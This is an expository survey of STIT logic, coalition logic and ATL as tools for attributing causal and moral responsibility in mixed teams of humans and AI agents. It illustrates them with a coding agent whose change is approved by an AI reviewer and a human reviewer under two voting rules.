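# Formal logics of agency and responsibility in teams of humans and AI agents

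## The question, the models and a worked example

Formal logics of agency are mathematical languages for stating what a person, a program or a group brings about, and what each could have prevented. Three matter for teams of people and AI agents. STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", comes from the philosophy of action. Coalition logic describes what a group can force in a single step of a game, and alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends this to strategies over time. When such a team produces a harm, people usually give loose answers about who brought it about and who could have stopped it. Each of these logics gives those questions an exact meaning.

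*Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Dastani, 2025) treats this as a question of AI safety. After an unsafe outcome, one wants to know which actions by which agents caused it and whether anyone could have prevented it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a bystander may be able to prevent a drowning that she did nothing to cause.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) define a team broadly as one or more humans and one or more AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal, and they find five distinct types in 53 experimental papers. The types differ partly in how far each member's results depend on what the others do, and most disputes about responsibility in a team are about that dependence.

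### Cause, blame and liability

Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that turns right at a junction and hits a pedestrian, Alice, because a building blocked its view of her. The car's turn caused the injury, but whether the car deserves blame also depends on what it knew, whether it could have requested information from a second car that had a clear view of Alice, and what the traffic rules required. Dastani and Yazdanpanah leave the question of who must pay to the courts, with formal tools to aid the courts' reasoning.

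The logics deal mainly with the causal claim. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as causally responsible for a state of affairs if the agent caused it by making a certain choice, and treats this as necessary for both legal and moral responsibility. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the law has exceptions. For example, employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause at work.

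The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment that a person is morally responsible for bad or wrong behaviour. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) place "agentive" responsibility between causation and moral responsibility. An agent has agentive responsibility for an outcome if it contributed to the outcome and knew that its actions would, or at least could, do so. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which they do not try to formalise because philosophers disagree too widely about its criteria. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) avoid the word "blameworthiness" because their definitions ignore values, virtues and intent.

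A standard philosophical account, due to Braham and van Hees, shows what the logics cover and what they leave out. It sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible for an outcome:

- the agent acts autonomously and intentionally, and can tell right from wrong
- a causal relation links the agent's action to the outcome
- the agent had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

STIT logic, coalition logic and ATL precisely define the causal relation and the opportunity to do otherwise, but they assume agency, as Baier and colleagues acknowledge of their own model. Agency is the most contested of the three conditions for an AI system, so the verdict "the coding agent was responsible" should be taken to mean only that the agent played a causal role, not that anyone should resent, punish or sue it.

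### Looking back and looking ahead

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. A group has forward-looking responsibility for a situation if it is able to avoid it, and backward-looking responsibility if the situation has occurred and the group was able to avoid it. Backward-looking responsibility can help justify liability or sanctions, and forward-looking responsibility is useful to designers. For example, if a company makes a human reviewer answerable for stopping dangerous code, somebody should check before launch that the approval procedure enables the reviewer to stop it.

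Parker and colleagues use "forward-looking" differently, to mean an obligation to bring about or prevent a state of affairs. An agent can easily have the ability to do something without the obligation, or the reverse. An off-duty lifeguard may be able to save a swimmer without having the job of doing so, and a badly run firm may assign duties that nobody can fulfil. A model of who can do what shows who has the ability, but the obligation has to come from a contract, a law or a company policy.

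Parker et al. and De Giacomo et al. also study *anticipation*, in which an agent predicts, before acting, what backward-looking responsibility it might bear if it follows a given plan.

### A coding agent and two reviewers

Take a team of three. A coding agent C writes a change to a piece of software, and the change is either safe or risky. An AI reviewer R and a human reviewer H then each approve or block it, at the same time and without seeing the other's vote. Two versions of the team differ only in the approval rule:

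- **Rule 1 (both must approve).** A risky change ships only if R and H both approve it.
- **Rule 2 (either approval suffices).** A risky change ships if at least one of R and H approves it.

Shipping a risky change always causes the harm, and nothing else does. In the actual history, C writes a risky change, R and H both approve it, and harm follows.

| C writes | R | H | Under Rule 1 | Under Rule 2 |
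|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe change | either vote | either vote | no harm | no harm |
| risky change | blocks | blocks | no harm | no harm |
| risky change | approves | blocks | no harm | harm |
| risky change | blocks | approves | no harm | harm |
| **risky change (actual)** | **approves** | **approves** | **harm** | **harm** |

A log of that day would show a risky change, two approvals and a harm under either rule. Any difference in responsibility between the two versions of the team therefore has to come from the two rows in which the reviewers split, and neither of those cases occurred.

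In Hughes and Habli's terms, the reviewers depend on C *sequentially*, since they cannot act until C has acted, while R and H are *pooled*, meaning that each contributes to the result without interacting with the other. The vote is deliberately simultaneous, because the order of decisions can matter a great deal. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows this with Montana's procedure for executive clemency. A board first recommends or denies clemency, and if it recommends clemency, the governor grants or refuses it. The prisoner goes free only if both agree. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor could have freed the prisoner, but the board had no way to ensure his release. If the governor instead decides first and refuses, the governor had no sure way to free the prisoner either, because the board could still have denied clemency after a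 grant. Changing the order therefore changes the verdict on the governor, even though the board and the governor each have a veto in both cases.

### Turning the team into a model

To compute anything about this team, one needs a model with exact parts. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), define the kind that most of this literature uses, the concurrent game structure. *Inquisitive Action Logic* (2026) still relies on the same idea: at each stage the simultaneous actions of all the agents determine what comes next. Formally the structure is a tuple $\langle k, Q, \Pi, \pi, d, \delta \rangle$, which for the coding team has these parts:

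- $k$ is the number of agents, here three.
- $Q$ is a finite set of *states*, the situations the system can be in. Five are enough: the start, a safe change awaiting review, a risky change awaiting review, harm, and no harm.
- $\Pi$ is a set of propositions, the basic facts one wants to talk about, such as "harm has occurred".
- $\pi$ is the labelling, which gives the propositions that are true in each state.
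- $d$ gives the number of actions open to each agent in each state, always at least one. At the start C has two actions, while R and H have only a dummy action, waiting.
- $\delta$ is the transition function. It takes a state and one action from every agent and yields exactly one next state.

The model has twelve transitions, one for each combination of actions in each state. Two start from the initial state, four from each of the two states in which a change awaits review, and one from each of the two end states, which loop back to themselves. Rules 1 and 2 share the first five parts of the tuple and differ in two of the twelve entries of $\delta$, the ones for the two split votes on a risky change.

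An *agent* is any team member that the model treats as making choices. Calling something an agent does not imply that it has a mind. In Alur and colleagues' first example, the players are two computer processes that can each switch one variable from false to true. A *coalition* is any set of agents, including a single agent or the whole team, so C, R and H form seven non-empty coalitions.

A *history* is a sequence of states and actions that occurred or could have occurred. Parker and colleagues record both states and actions, while Yazdanpanah and colleagues record only the states. Under Rule 2, three different pairs of votes lead from the risky change to the same harm, so a list of states alone would not show who approved.

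A *strategy* is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each situation. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, define it as a function from histories to actions, so an agent may respond to everything that has happened so far. H's strategy must cover both safe and risky changes, which gives H four strategies: approve both, block both, approve only safe changes, or approve only risky ones. H actually approved a risky change, which fits two of the four. Logs of behaviour therefore only partly identify an agent's strategy, a difficulty De Giacomo and colleagues also raise. The strategy an AI agent actually runs is its *policy*, usually a trained neural network.

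The count of four strategies is right only if H can tell a risky change from a safe one. If H cannot, the only sensible strategies are to approve every change or to block every change. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call a strategy *uniform* when it picks the same action in situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and they argue that a realistic analysis should count only uniform strategies. In the basic version of the example, both reviewers can recognise a risky change.

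### Three tests of responsibility

A coalition has **seeing-to-it responsibility** for an outcome if its actual choice guaranteed the outcome and the outcome was not already inevitable, as a sunrise is. Parker and colleagues, who use the common name "active responsibility", give the example of two vehicles at a junction, each of which can move or wait at each of two steps. A vehicle that waits both times has seen to it that it does not cross, because it would not have crossed whatever the other vehicle did. If both move at the first step and collide, neither has seen to it that they collide, because the other could have waited.

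A coalition passes the **guaranteed prevention** test if, at some point in the history, it had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever everyone else did. Shi's "counterfactual responsibility" and Baier and colleagues' "strategic backward responsibility" are versions of this test. Baier and colleagues add that the strategy has to work given what the coalition knew at the time.

**Prevention with others fixed** is easier to pass. It requires only that the coalition could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. De Giacomo and colleagues call this "passive responsibility", and Baier and colleagues show that their version matches the "but-for" test of causation, under which the outcome would not have occurred but for what the coalition did.

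A coin game from Baier and colleagues shows how the last two tests differ. Two players independently choose heads or tails, and the bad event is a mismatch. Suppose one picks heads and the other tails. Either could have produced a match by switching, so each passes the test of prevention with others fixed. But neither had a choice that would have guaranteed a match, so neither passes the test of guaranteed prevention. Any player who passes the test of guaranteed prevention also passes the test with others fixed, because a strategy that works whatever the others do also works against what they actually did.

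The coin game also illustrates the usual complaint about prevention with others fixed, which is that it relies on hindsight, treating a player as if she had known the other's choice. De Giacomo and colleagues accept that this is responsibility only in a weak sense, and they define a stricter, "inexcusable" form. For this form, the agent must have had an alternative strategy that would have avoided the outcome in the actual case and that also avoids it against every behaviour of the environment for which the agent's own strategy does. An agent who passed up such an alternative cannot plead ignorance of what the environment would do.

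The phrase "acted as they did" is clear for two simultaneous votes, but it is somewhat ambiguous when agents act in sequence. If an early action changes, the later agents face a situation that never actually arose, and one has to decide whether to hold their *actions* or their *strategies* fixed. Parker and colleagues fix the planned sequences of actions, Baier and colleagues fix the strategies, and the verdicts can differ. For C the choice makes no difference, because no pair of votes turns a safe change into a harm.

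The definitions imply that if one coalition's choice guaranteed the harm, no coalition made up entirely of outsiders could have prevented it with that choice held fixed. This is useful when checking verdicts by hand. Adding members to a coalition that could have guaranteed prevention never takes that ability away, so the whole team tends to meet the condition whenever any part of it does. To avoid this, Baier and colleagues and Yazdanpanah and colleagues count only a *minimal group*, a coalition that meets the condition while no smaller coalition inside it does.

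### What model checking takes in and returns

Model checking means computing automatically whether a formula is true in a given model, here a concurrent game structure. In the coding team, the formula might state that H has a strategy that avoids harm whatever C and R do. Many checkers also return the full set of states in which the formula holds. To find the states from which a coalition can avoid harm, a checker can start with all the harmless states and remove each one in which no joint action of the coalition guarantees that the next state is also in the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

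The backward-looking tests require information beyond the structure. Guaranteed prevention also requires the history, because the coalition may have had its chance to prevent the harm at any state along it. Seeing-to-it responsibility requires the coalition's actual choice, and prevention with others fixed requires everyone else's behaviour. With seven coalitions, three tests and two rules, there are 42 yes-or-no questions about a single harm in the example.

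Every answer holds for the model, which a person had to build. Alur and colleagues describe what a checker examines as a finite-state *abstraction* of a system. If R could also have sent the change back to C for a rewrite, but the modeller left that action out, a checker may wrongly report that R could not have prevented a harm. The opposite mistake, including an action that R could not have taken, is harder to catch when R is a neural network. The modeller lists "block" among R's actions, but it is not obvious in what sense the trained policy could have blocked the particular change it was shown.

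## STIT logic and seeing to it that a harm occurs

STIT logic deals with sentences of the form "this agent sees to it that such-and-such is the case". Canavotto (2020), in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, traces the idea to St Anselm and dates its modern revival to the 1960s. Brian Chellas contributed an early proposal to that revival. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed a newer theory in papers from 1988 onwards and a 2001 book, and John Horty extended it to groups and strategies, also in 2001. More than twenty years after his early proposal, Chellas compared it with the newer theory in *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*.

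Coalition logic and ATL describe what agents can do. Canavotto points out that a judgment of responsibility also depends on what they actually did, and STIT represents both. STIT is therefore the obvious logic to try for an exact definition of seeing-to-it responsibility.

### Moments, histories and choices

STIT assumes that the future is open. A model contains a set of *moments* and an ordering, where $m < m'$ means $m$ comes before $m'$. No moment comes before itself, the ordering is transitive, and of any two different moments that precede a third, one precedes the other. This last condition gives each moment a single past, but a moment can have several futures, so the moments form a tree that branches forwards.

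In STIT, a *history* is one complete path through the tree, including its future. Several histories can pass through the same moment, and they share everything up to it. Harm may follow in some of them but not in others, so a sentence is true or false at a pair of a moment and a history, written $m/h$.

At each moment, each agent has a *partition* of the histories passing through that moment, which divides them all into groups that do not overlap. Each group, or cell, is one choice open to the agent. In Canavotto's example, Alice picks the ace of spades from fifty-two face-up cards. Her pick rules out every history in which she holds a different card, but it leaves open what her opponent will pick next. STIT represents her act only by the histories it leaves open. The standard language has no names for actions such as "picking a card" or "approving a change".

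These partitions must meet two conditions. First, no choice at a moment can separate histories that only divide later. Second, every combination of choices, one per agent, must have at least one history in common. This second condition is called *independence of agents*, and Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, call it the signature thesis of STIT theory.

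In the coding team, eight histories pass through the start, four for the possible pairs of votes on a safe change and four for those on a risky one. C's two choices divide the histories into these two sets. R and H can only wait, so each has a single cell containing all eight. The four histories with a risky change have not yet divided, so no one can choose among them at the start.

Once C has written the risky change, only those four histories remain. We label them $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$, with R's vote first and H's second, $a$ for approving and $b$ for blocking. R's two choices are $\{aa, ab\}$ and $\{ba, bb\}$. H's are $\{aa, ba\}$ and $\{ab, bb\}$. C can only wait, so its single choice contains all four histories.

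A group's choice is the *intersection* of its members' choices, that is, the histories that all of them leave open. R and H both approved, so their joint choice is $\{aa, ab\} \cap \{aa, ba\} = \{aa\}$. Bigger groups have finer partitions and so more control over what happens.

*Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (Boudou and Lorini, 2018) interprets STIT directly on concurrent game structures, the kind used for the example. These structures satisfy independence automatically, because the transition function gives a next state for every combination of available actions.

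### The Chellas and deliberative operators

Write $\mathrm{Choice}^m_G(h)$ for the cell that contains $h$ in coalition $G$'s partition at moment $m$. It is what $G$ does at $m$ if $h$ is the actual history. Two truth conditions do most of the work:

$$m/h \models \Box\varphi \iff m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every history } h' \text{ through } m$$

$$m/h \models [G]\varphi \iff m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every history } h' \in \mathrm{Choice}^m_G(h)$$

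The first defines $\varphi$ as *settled* if it holds however things go from here. The second defines the *Chellas operator*, under which $G$ sees to it that $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ holds on every history that $G$'s actual choice leaves open, whatever the other agents do.

The Chellas operator has the odd consequence that every agent sees to it that anything already settled is true. Whatever is settled is true on every history, so it is true on every history in any agent's cell. When the reviewers vote, it is already settled that the change is risky and that two and two make four, so by this operator H sees to it that both are true.

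The *deliberative operator* removes such cases by adding that the result was not settled:

$$[G]^{d}\varphi \;=\; [G]\varphi \wedge \neg\Box\varphi$$

Franz von Kutschera proposed the deliberative stit operator in 1986, and Horty arrived at it independently in 1989. *The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty, 1995) connects the name with Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about future things that could turn out otherwise. The name does not imply that the agent deliberated. Logicians usually take the Chellas operator as basic because it is technically more convenient. This loses no expressive power, since each operator can be defined in terms of the other.

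The deliberative operator expresses seeing-to-it responsibility exactly. Its added condition, that $\varphi$ was not settled, implies that $\varphi$ fails on some history outside $G$'s actual cell. $G$ therefore had another choice that would have allowed $\varphi$ to fail, though not necessarily one that would have *ensured* that it failed.

$G$ is able to see to it that $\varphi$ if $\Diamond[G]\varphi$ is true, where $\Diamond$ means "on some history through this moment". This means $G$ has a choice that guarantees $\varphi$ whatever the others do.

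### Who saw to the harm

To reach the verdicts for the coding team, we only need to check which histories lead to harm. Under Rule 1, where both reviewers must approve, harm follows only on $aa$. Under Rule 2, where either approval is enough, it follows on $aa$, $ab$ and $ba$. The table shows the results of applying the deliberative operator to "harm will follow" at the moment of review.

| Coalition | Histories its actual choice leaves open | Sees to the harm under Rule 1? | Sees to the harm under Rule 2? |
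|---|---|---|---|
| C | $aa$, $ab$, $ba$, $bb$ | no | no |
| R | $aa$, $ab$ | no | yes |
| H | $aa$, $ba$ | no | yes |
| R and H | $aa$ | yes | yes |

C can only wait at this moment, so adding C to any other row changes nothing, and the four rows cover all seven coalitions. Under Rule 1, the minimal group is the pair of reviewers. Under Rule 2, R alone and H alone are each minimal groups, even though the reviewers cast the same votes under both rules.

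C chose before the reviewers did, and writing a risky change left four histories open. One of them leads to harm under Rule 1 and three under Rule 2, so C's choice did not guarantee harm under either rule. C did see to it that the change was risky, since it is risky on all four of these histories and not on the four that begin with a safe change. STIT therefore attributes the flaw to C but not the harm, solely because the reviewers could have stopped the harm.

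At the start, the whole team did not see to the harm either, because the votes were still open. Such a verdict is relative to a moment, so an investigator has to say which one she means.

### What independence rules out

Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. It implies that R can guarantee that H sees to $\varphi$ only if $\varphi$ is already settled. In symbols, $[R][H]\varphi$ is true only when $\Box\varphi$ is. To see why, suppose R's choice guarantees that H sees to $\varphi$. By independence, R's choice is compatible with each of H's choices, so R's cell contains, for each of those choices, a history on which H makes it. On that history, H's choice guarantees $\varphi$. Therefore $\varphi$ holds whatever H chooses, which is what $\Box\varphi$ means.

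Canavotto concludes that standard STIT cannot represent, except trivially, one agent making another do something or preventing another from doing something. If R could lock H's voting screen at the moment of the vote, standard STIT would have no model of the case. Alexandru Baltag, Canavotto and Sonja Smets have refined STIT to handle agents who interfere with one another by adding action types that can oppose one another.

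Influence over time is easier to represent, but still awkward. Suppose C attaches a persuasive note to its risky change, and R approves because of it. A modeller can put the note at an earlier moment, but to say that the note *made* R approve, she would have to remove "block" from R's later choices, which would imply that R could not have blocked. Most people would want to say that the note influenced R but left R able to block.

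Independence also ensures that any coalition that passes the test of guaranteed prevention passes the test with others fixed, because its preventive choice has to be compatible with what the others actually did. If we delete the history $ba$ from Rule 2, R never blocks when H approves. R can then guarantee no harm by blocking, since H blocks whenever R does. But R could not have prevented the harm with H's approval held fixed, because no remaining history combines that approval with a block by R. Streit's *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* uses a three-world model of this shape to show that, without independence, passing the first test no longer implies passing the second. The votes of two reviewers that are copies of one model may well be linked in this way.

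### Active and passive responsibility

*A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (Lorini, Longin and Mayor, 2014) extended STIT to study how agents attribute responsibility to themselves and others, and how emotions such as guilt, pride and moral disapproval depend on these attributions. Much later work distinguishes *active* responsibility, for ensuring a state of affairs, from *passive* responsibility, for failing to prevent it. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance credit Lorini, Longin and Mayor with this distinction.

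Active and passive responsibility are both expressed with the same STIT operator. An agent $i$ is actively responsible for an outcome $\varphi$ if it saw to it that $\varphi$ occurred, written $[i]\varphi$. It is passively responsible if $\varphi$ occurred and the agent did not see to it that $\varphi$ was avoided, written $[i]\neg\varphi$, but might have. Definitions in the literature differ on what "might have" means.

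Lorini and colleagues also distinguish three stages of knowledge: before an agent chooses, after it has chosen but before it knows the others' choices, and after all the choices are public. Suppose H approves the change knowing it is risky. Under Rule 2, as soon as H has voted, H can know that harm will follow, because H's own vote guarantees it. Under Rule 1, H can know this only after R's vote becomes public. So it would make sense for H to feel guilty at the moment of voting under Rule 2, but under Rule 1 H could at most feel uneasy about taking a risk.

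### Knowing and unknowing action

*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of \`Mens Rea'* (Broersen 2009) adds knowledge to STIT to formalise the legal idea of a guilty mind. In this version actions take effect at the next moment, which suits cases where a harm follows a vote. An agent *knowingly* sees to it that $\varphi$, written $K_a[a]\varphi$, if it sees to it that $\varphi$ in every pair of a state and a history that it cannot tell apart from the actual pair. If knowledge were defined over states alone, an agent could be unsure about its surroundings but never about what it was doing.

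Broersen gives the example of a train passenger who unknowingly carries a dangerous infection. By choosing a particular seat, the passenger fatally infects the person in the next seat. The passenger could have sat elsewhere, but saw to the infection unknowingly. Broersen concludes that this was not a voluntary act of the kind that criminal guilt requires.

H is in the passenger's position if H cannot tell risky changes from safe ones. Under Rule 2, H's approval guarantees harm when the change is risky and no harm when it is safe. If H approves a risky change, H sees to the harm, but not knowingly, because H cannot rule out that the change is safe. The plain STIT verdict is the same as for a reviewer who fully understood the change.

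Broersen then defines several kinds of duty by when an agent violates them. For a duty to ensure that no harm follows, the conditions are:

- strict liability: the agent violates the duty if its choice does not guarantee that no harm follows, whatever it knows
- strict liability, weaker version: the agent violates the duty only if its choice guarantees harm
- recklessness: the agent violates the duty if it does not *knowingly* guarantee that no harm follows
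- knowing violation: the agent violates the duty only if it knowingly guarantees harm.

If H recognises the risk and approves the change under Rule 1, H violates only the first and third duties. Under Rule 2, the same approval violates all four. If H cannot recognise risky changes, approving one under Rule 2 violates only the first three.

Under Rule 2, H would violate the first and third duties whichever way H voted, because R may approve the change even if H blocks it, and so H cannot guarantee that no harm follows. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) compares ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". The version that follows from Horty's approach requires the agent to be able to see to what it ought to do, $\Diamond[i]\varphi$. On that version, H has no duty under Rule 2 to ensure that a risky change does no harm, though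 H can have a duty to block it.

A stronger version requires *control*, meaning that the agent can guarantee either the required result or its opposite. Under Rule 1, H can guarantee that no harm follows but cannot guarantee harm, so the control version would excuse H from the duty in exactly the team where H has a veto. Van Berkel and Lyon suspect that this version is too strong, and the example seems to support this. A company would do better to define a reviewer's duty in terms of the vote, which the reviewer controls under either rule.

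Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) add belief and intention to STIT logic in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*. They distinguish causal responsibility (who brought the outcome about), informational responsibility (who did so knowingly) and motivational responsibility (who did so intentionally), each with an active and a passive form. They also define three kinds of "ought", based on what is objectively best, what is subjectively best for the agent, and which action has the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs.

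Combining these gives degrees of blame. Suppose an agent ought, in all three senses, to have ensured that no harm followed, but harm follows. Blame is highest if the agent knowingly and intentionally refrained from ensuring this. It is lower if the agent refrained knowingly but not intentionally, lower again if the agent intended to refrain but was unaware of doing so, and lowest if neither applies. An H who approves a change under Rule 1, knowing that approval ensures nothing but not intending to let harm happen, bears the second-highest degree of blame.

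Taken alone, their passive causal form makes every agent passively responsible for every fact. It requires that $\varphi$ is true and that the agent did not see to it that $\varphi$ is false, but nobody can see to it that a true sentence is false, so the second requirement adds nothing. The "ought" makes the account selective. An agent ought to ensure a result only if all of its best available choices ensure it, so the account again requires that the agent could have prevented $\varphi$. Ramírez Abarca's later thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), merges these extensions and gives axioms for the resulting logics.

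Facts about the intentions of a language model such as C must come from outside the logic. If a modeller enters "C intended the flaw", the calculation will yield a high degree of blame, but that result is only as reliable as the evidence for the intention.

### Two definitions of failing to prevent

Streit compares two STIT definitions of passive responsibility, both of which start from the fact that $\varphi$ occurred:

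$$\varphi \wedge \Diamond[G]\neg\varphi \qquad\qquad \varphi \wedge \langle Ag \setminus G\rangle[Ag]\neg\varphi$$

Here $Ag$ is the set of all agents, and $\langle J\rangle\psi$ means that $\psi$ is still possible given what $J$ actually did. The first formula expresses guaranteed prevention in a single step, and the second expresses prevention with the others' actions fixed. Streit traces the first to Bentzen's thesis, *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (2010), and says Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao are among those who have used it recently. Naumov and Tao (2023) call responsibility based on alternative possibilities "counterfactual" and contrast it with responsibility for seeing-to-it. Marek Sergot proposed the second formula as an improvement on the first.

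In Streit's version of Sergot's argument, Alice and Bob can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice takes it out, Bob does not, and it happens to rain. Most people would say that Alice is responsible for the damage. But she did not guarantee it, because it might not have rained, and she could not have guaranteed preventing it, because Bob might have taken the vase out himself. Only the definition that holds Bob's behaviour fixed counts Alice as responsible.

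Streit offers a counterexample to all the definitions so far. Alice and Bob are made to shoot an innocent person, and each can secretly load a blank. One bullet may or may not kill, but two certainly will. Both load bullets and the victim dies. Neither alone guaranteed the death, since the other might have loaded a blank. Neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, even with the other's bullet held fixed, since one bullet might have been enough.

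According to Streit, both definitions are limiting cases of a single principle, that an agent is responsible if it could have made the outcome less likely. On one reading of this principle, the agent compares its options without taking the others' behaviour as given; on the other, it takes what they actually did as fixed. Each reading yields one active and one passive definition when the relevant probabilities are zero or one. The fourth definition, which Streit had not seen in earlier work, handles the shooting because, given what the other person did, each shooter's bullet made the death certain, whereas a blank would have left it uncertain.

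So which definition is right depends on the background assumptions. If agents know what the others will do, Streit thinks it is clearly better to hold the others' actions fixed. If they don't, guaranteed prevention seems more appropriate. This persuasively explains why the two camps kept producing counterexamples to each other. R and H vote without knowing each other's vote, so a judgment about how each *should have* voted calls for guaranteed prevention. An engineer reconstructing which vote would have changed the result can reasonably hold the other vote fixed. In the coding team, both definitions give the same result for every coalition at the moment of review, so the choice between them doesn't matter there, but they give different results in the game of matching coins.

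### Is a guarantee too strict?

Many people will find it strange that C did not see to the harm, since C wrote the flaw that caused it. C's choice fails the test because someone else could have stepped in, even though nobody did. Suppose C's changes originally shipped without review. A risky change would then guarantee harm, and C would see to that harm. The company then adds a reviewer who can block changes but in fact approves them all. C behaves exactly as before and the same harm follows, but C no longer sees to it. Guaranteeing a harm is therefore a poor definition of *causing* it in the everyday sense, and "C did not see to the harm" does not mean that C had nothing to do with it.

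The usual reply is that seeing-to-it was never meant to account for all responsibility by itself, and that the prevention tests cover the remaining cases. This reply can be made exact for a team like this one, where the joint action determines the next state. Suppose the harm occurred but coalition $G$'s choice did not guarantee it. Then $G$'s choice leaves open some harmless history, which can differ from the actual one only in what the agents outside $G$ do. Those agents together could therefore have prevented the harm while $G$ acted as it did. The converse also holds, so if a harm occurs and the team is divided into any two sides, either the first side guaranteed the harm or the second could have prevented it with the first side's actions held fixed, but not both.

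In the example, every member passes at least one test. Under either rule, C could have guaranteed no harm by writing a safe change. Under Rule 1, each reviewer could have stopped the harm by blocking the change, but neither saw to the harm alone. Under Rule 2, each reviewer saw to the harm and could not have stopped it alone.

The reply holds only if chance plays no part in the outcome. In the shooting case, Alice did not guarantee the death, but this does not mean that Bob could have prevented it, because the outcome can also depend on luck. A modeller could treat luck as another agent, but it might then follow that luck was the agent that could have prevented the death.

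The prevention tests also cover more than the remainder. Suppose a manager could have cancelled the release but did not. The manager and C both pass the test of guaranteed prevention, and neither saw to the harm. These tests therefore cannot separate the agent who wrote the flaw from someone who failed to intervene, although people often want to know that first. Parker and colleagues add a third, "contributive" form of responsibility to the active and passive forms.

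## Coalition logic and prevention in one step

The tests of prevention depend on what agents could have done, so they need a logic of ability. The simplest is coalition logic, which Pauly (2002) set out in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*. Simpler logics of action separately list the states each agent can bring about. Pauly points out that these lists do not determine what happens when two agents act at once to bring about different states. He therefore attaches a small game to every state. Each agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the next state, as in a concurrent game structure.

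### What a coalition can force

Pauly's operator $[C]\varphi$ means that coalition $C$ can force $\varphi$ in the next step, whatever everyone else does:

$$q \models [C]\varphi \iff \text{some joint action of } C \text{ leads from } q \text{ only to states where } \varphi \text{ holds}$$

$C$ has to commit to its action before it learns what the others do. The two tests of prevention differ in whether $C$ needs one action that works against everything the others might do, or only a good reply to each thing they might do. A single action that always works is much harder to find.

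The notation is easy to misread because STIT and coalition logic use the same brackets differently. In STIT, $[G]\varphi$ means that $G$'s *actual* choice guarantees $\varphi$. In coalition logic, $[C]\varphi$ means only that $C$ has *some* choice that would guarantee $\varphi$, which is written $\Diamond[C]\varphi$ in STIT.

Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* describes two robots that push a carriage around a circular track from opposite sides. The track has three positions, and the carriage starts at position 0. If both robots push or both wait, it stays there. If only robot 1 pushes, it moves to position 1, and if only robot 2 pushes, it moves to position 2. Robot 1 can force "0 or 1" by pushing, which keeps the carriage out of position 2, or "0 or 2" by waiting, which keeps it out of position 1. It cannot force the carriage into any particular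 position, and it cannot force both "0 or 1" and "0 or 2" at once, because it cannot push and wait at the same time.

The main axioms of coalition logic are:

- No coalition can force a contradiction.
- Every coalition can "force" a logical truth.
- A coalition that can force $\varphi$ and $\psi$ together can force $\varphi$.
- The whole team can force anything that is possible in the next step.
- *Superadditivity*: if $C$ can force $\varphi$, $D$ can force $\psi$, and $C$ and $D$ have no members in common, then together they can force both. In symbols, $[C]\varphi \wedge [D]\psi \rightarrow [C \cup D](\varphi \wedge \psi)$.

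Superadditivity holds because $C$ can guarantee its outcome whatever $D$ does, and vice versa. So if $C$ can force a harm, the rest of the team cannot force its absence, since otherwise the whole team could force a contradiction. But there may also be outcomes that $C$ cannot force and whose absence the rest of the team cannot force either. For example, robot 1 cannot force the carriage to stay at position 0, and robot 2 cannot force it to leave.

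Combining actions also makes the logic harder to reason with. Pauly shows that deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model is PSPACE-complete, and that it would be NP-complete without combined actions. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones.

### From ability to blame

When R and H review a risky change under Rule 1, where both must approve, $[H]\neg\text{harm}$ is true because H can veto the change. The formula is still true when H blocks the change and no harm occurs. Backward-looking responsibility also requires that the outcome occurred.

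Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, put the two parts into a single operator. They evaluate formulas on a *play*, which consists of an action for every agent and the outcome that followed. $B_C\varphi$, which they read as "$C$ is blamable for $\varphi$", is true on a play if

- $\varphi$ is true on that play, and
- $C$ had a joint action such that $\varphi$ is false on every play in which $C$ takes it.

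This is guaranteed prevention in one step. Unlike Pauly, they allow the same actions to lead to different outcomes, so chance can affect the result. Their basic propositions can describe actions as well as results, such as "H approved and harm followed".

Their opening example is a 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his cousin. The police arrested the children's grandfather, a convicted felon, for having a gun and for child endangerment. He guaranteed that he was breaking the law by possessing the gun. Leaving it within reach did not guarantee a death, since the children might never have touched it. But he could have prevented the death by locking the gun away, so he is blamable for it in Naumov and Tao's sense.

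Naumov and Tao base the definition on the principle of alternative possibilities, that moral responsibility for an act requires the ability to have acted otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt named the principle in 1969 in a paper arguing against it. Even its defenders treat this ability as only a *necessary* condition for responsibility. Naumov and Tao treat it as sufficient too, so "blamable" means much less here than in ordinary English.

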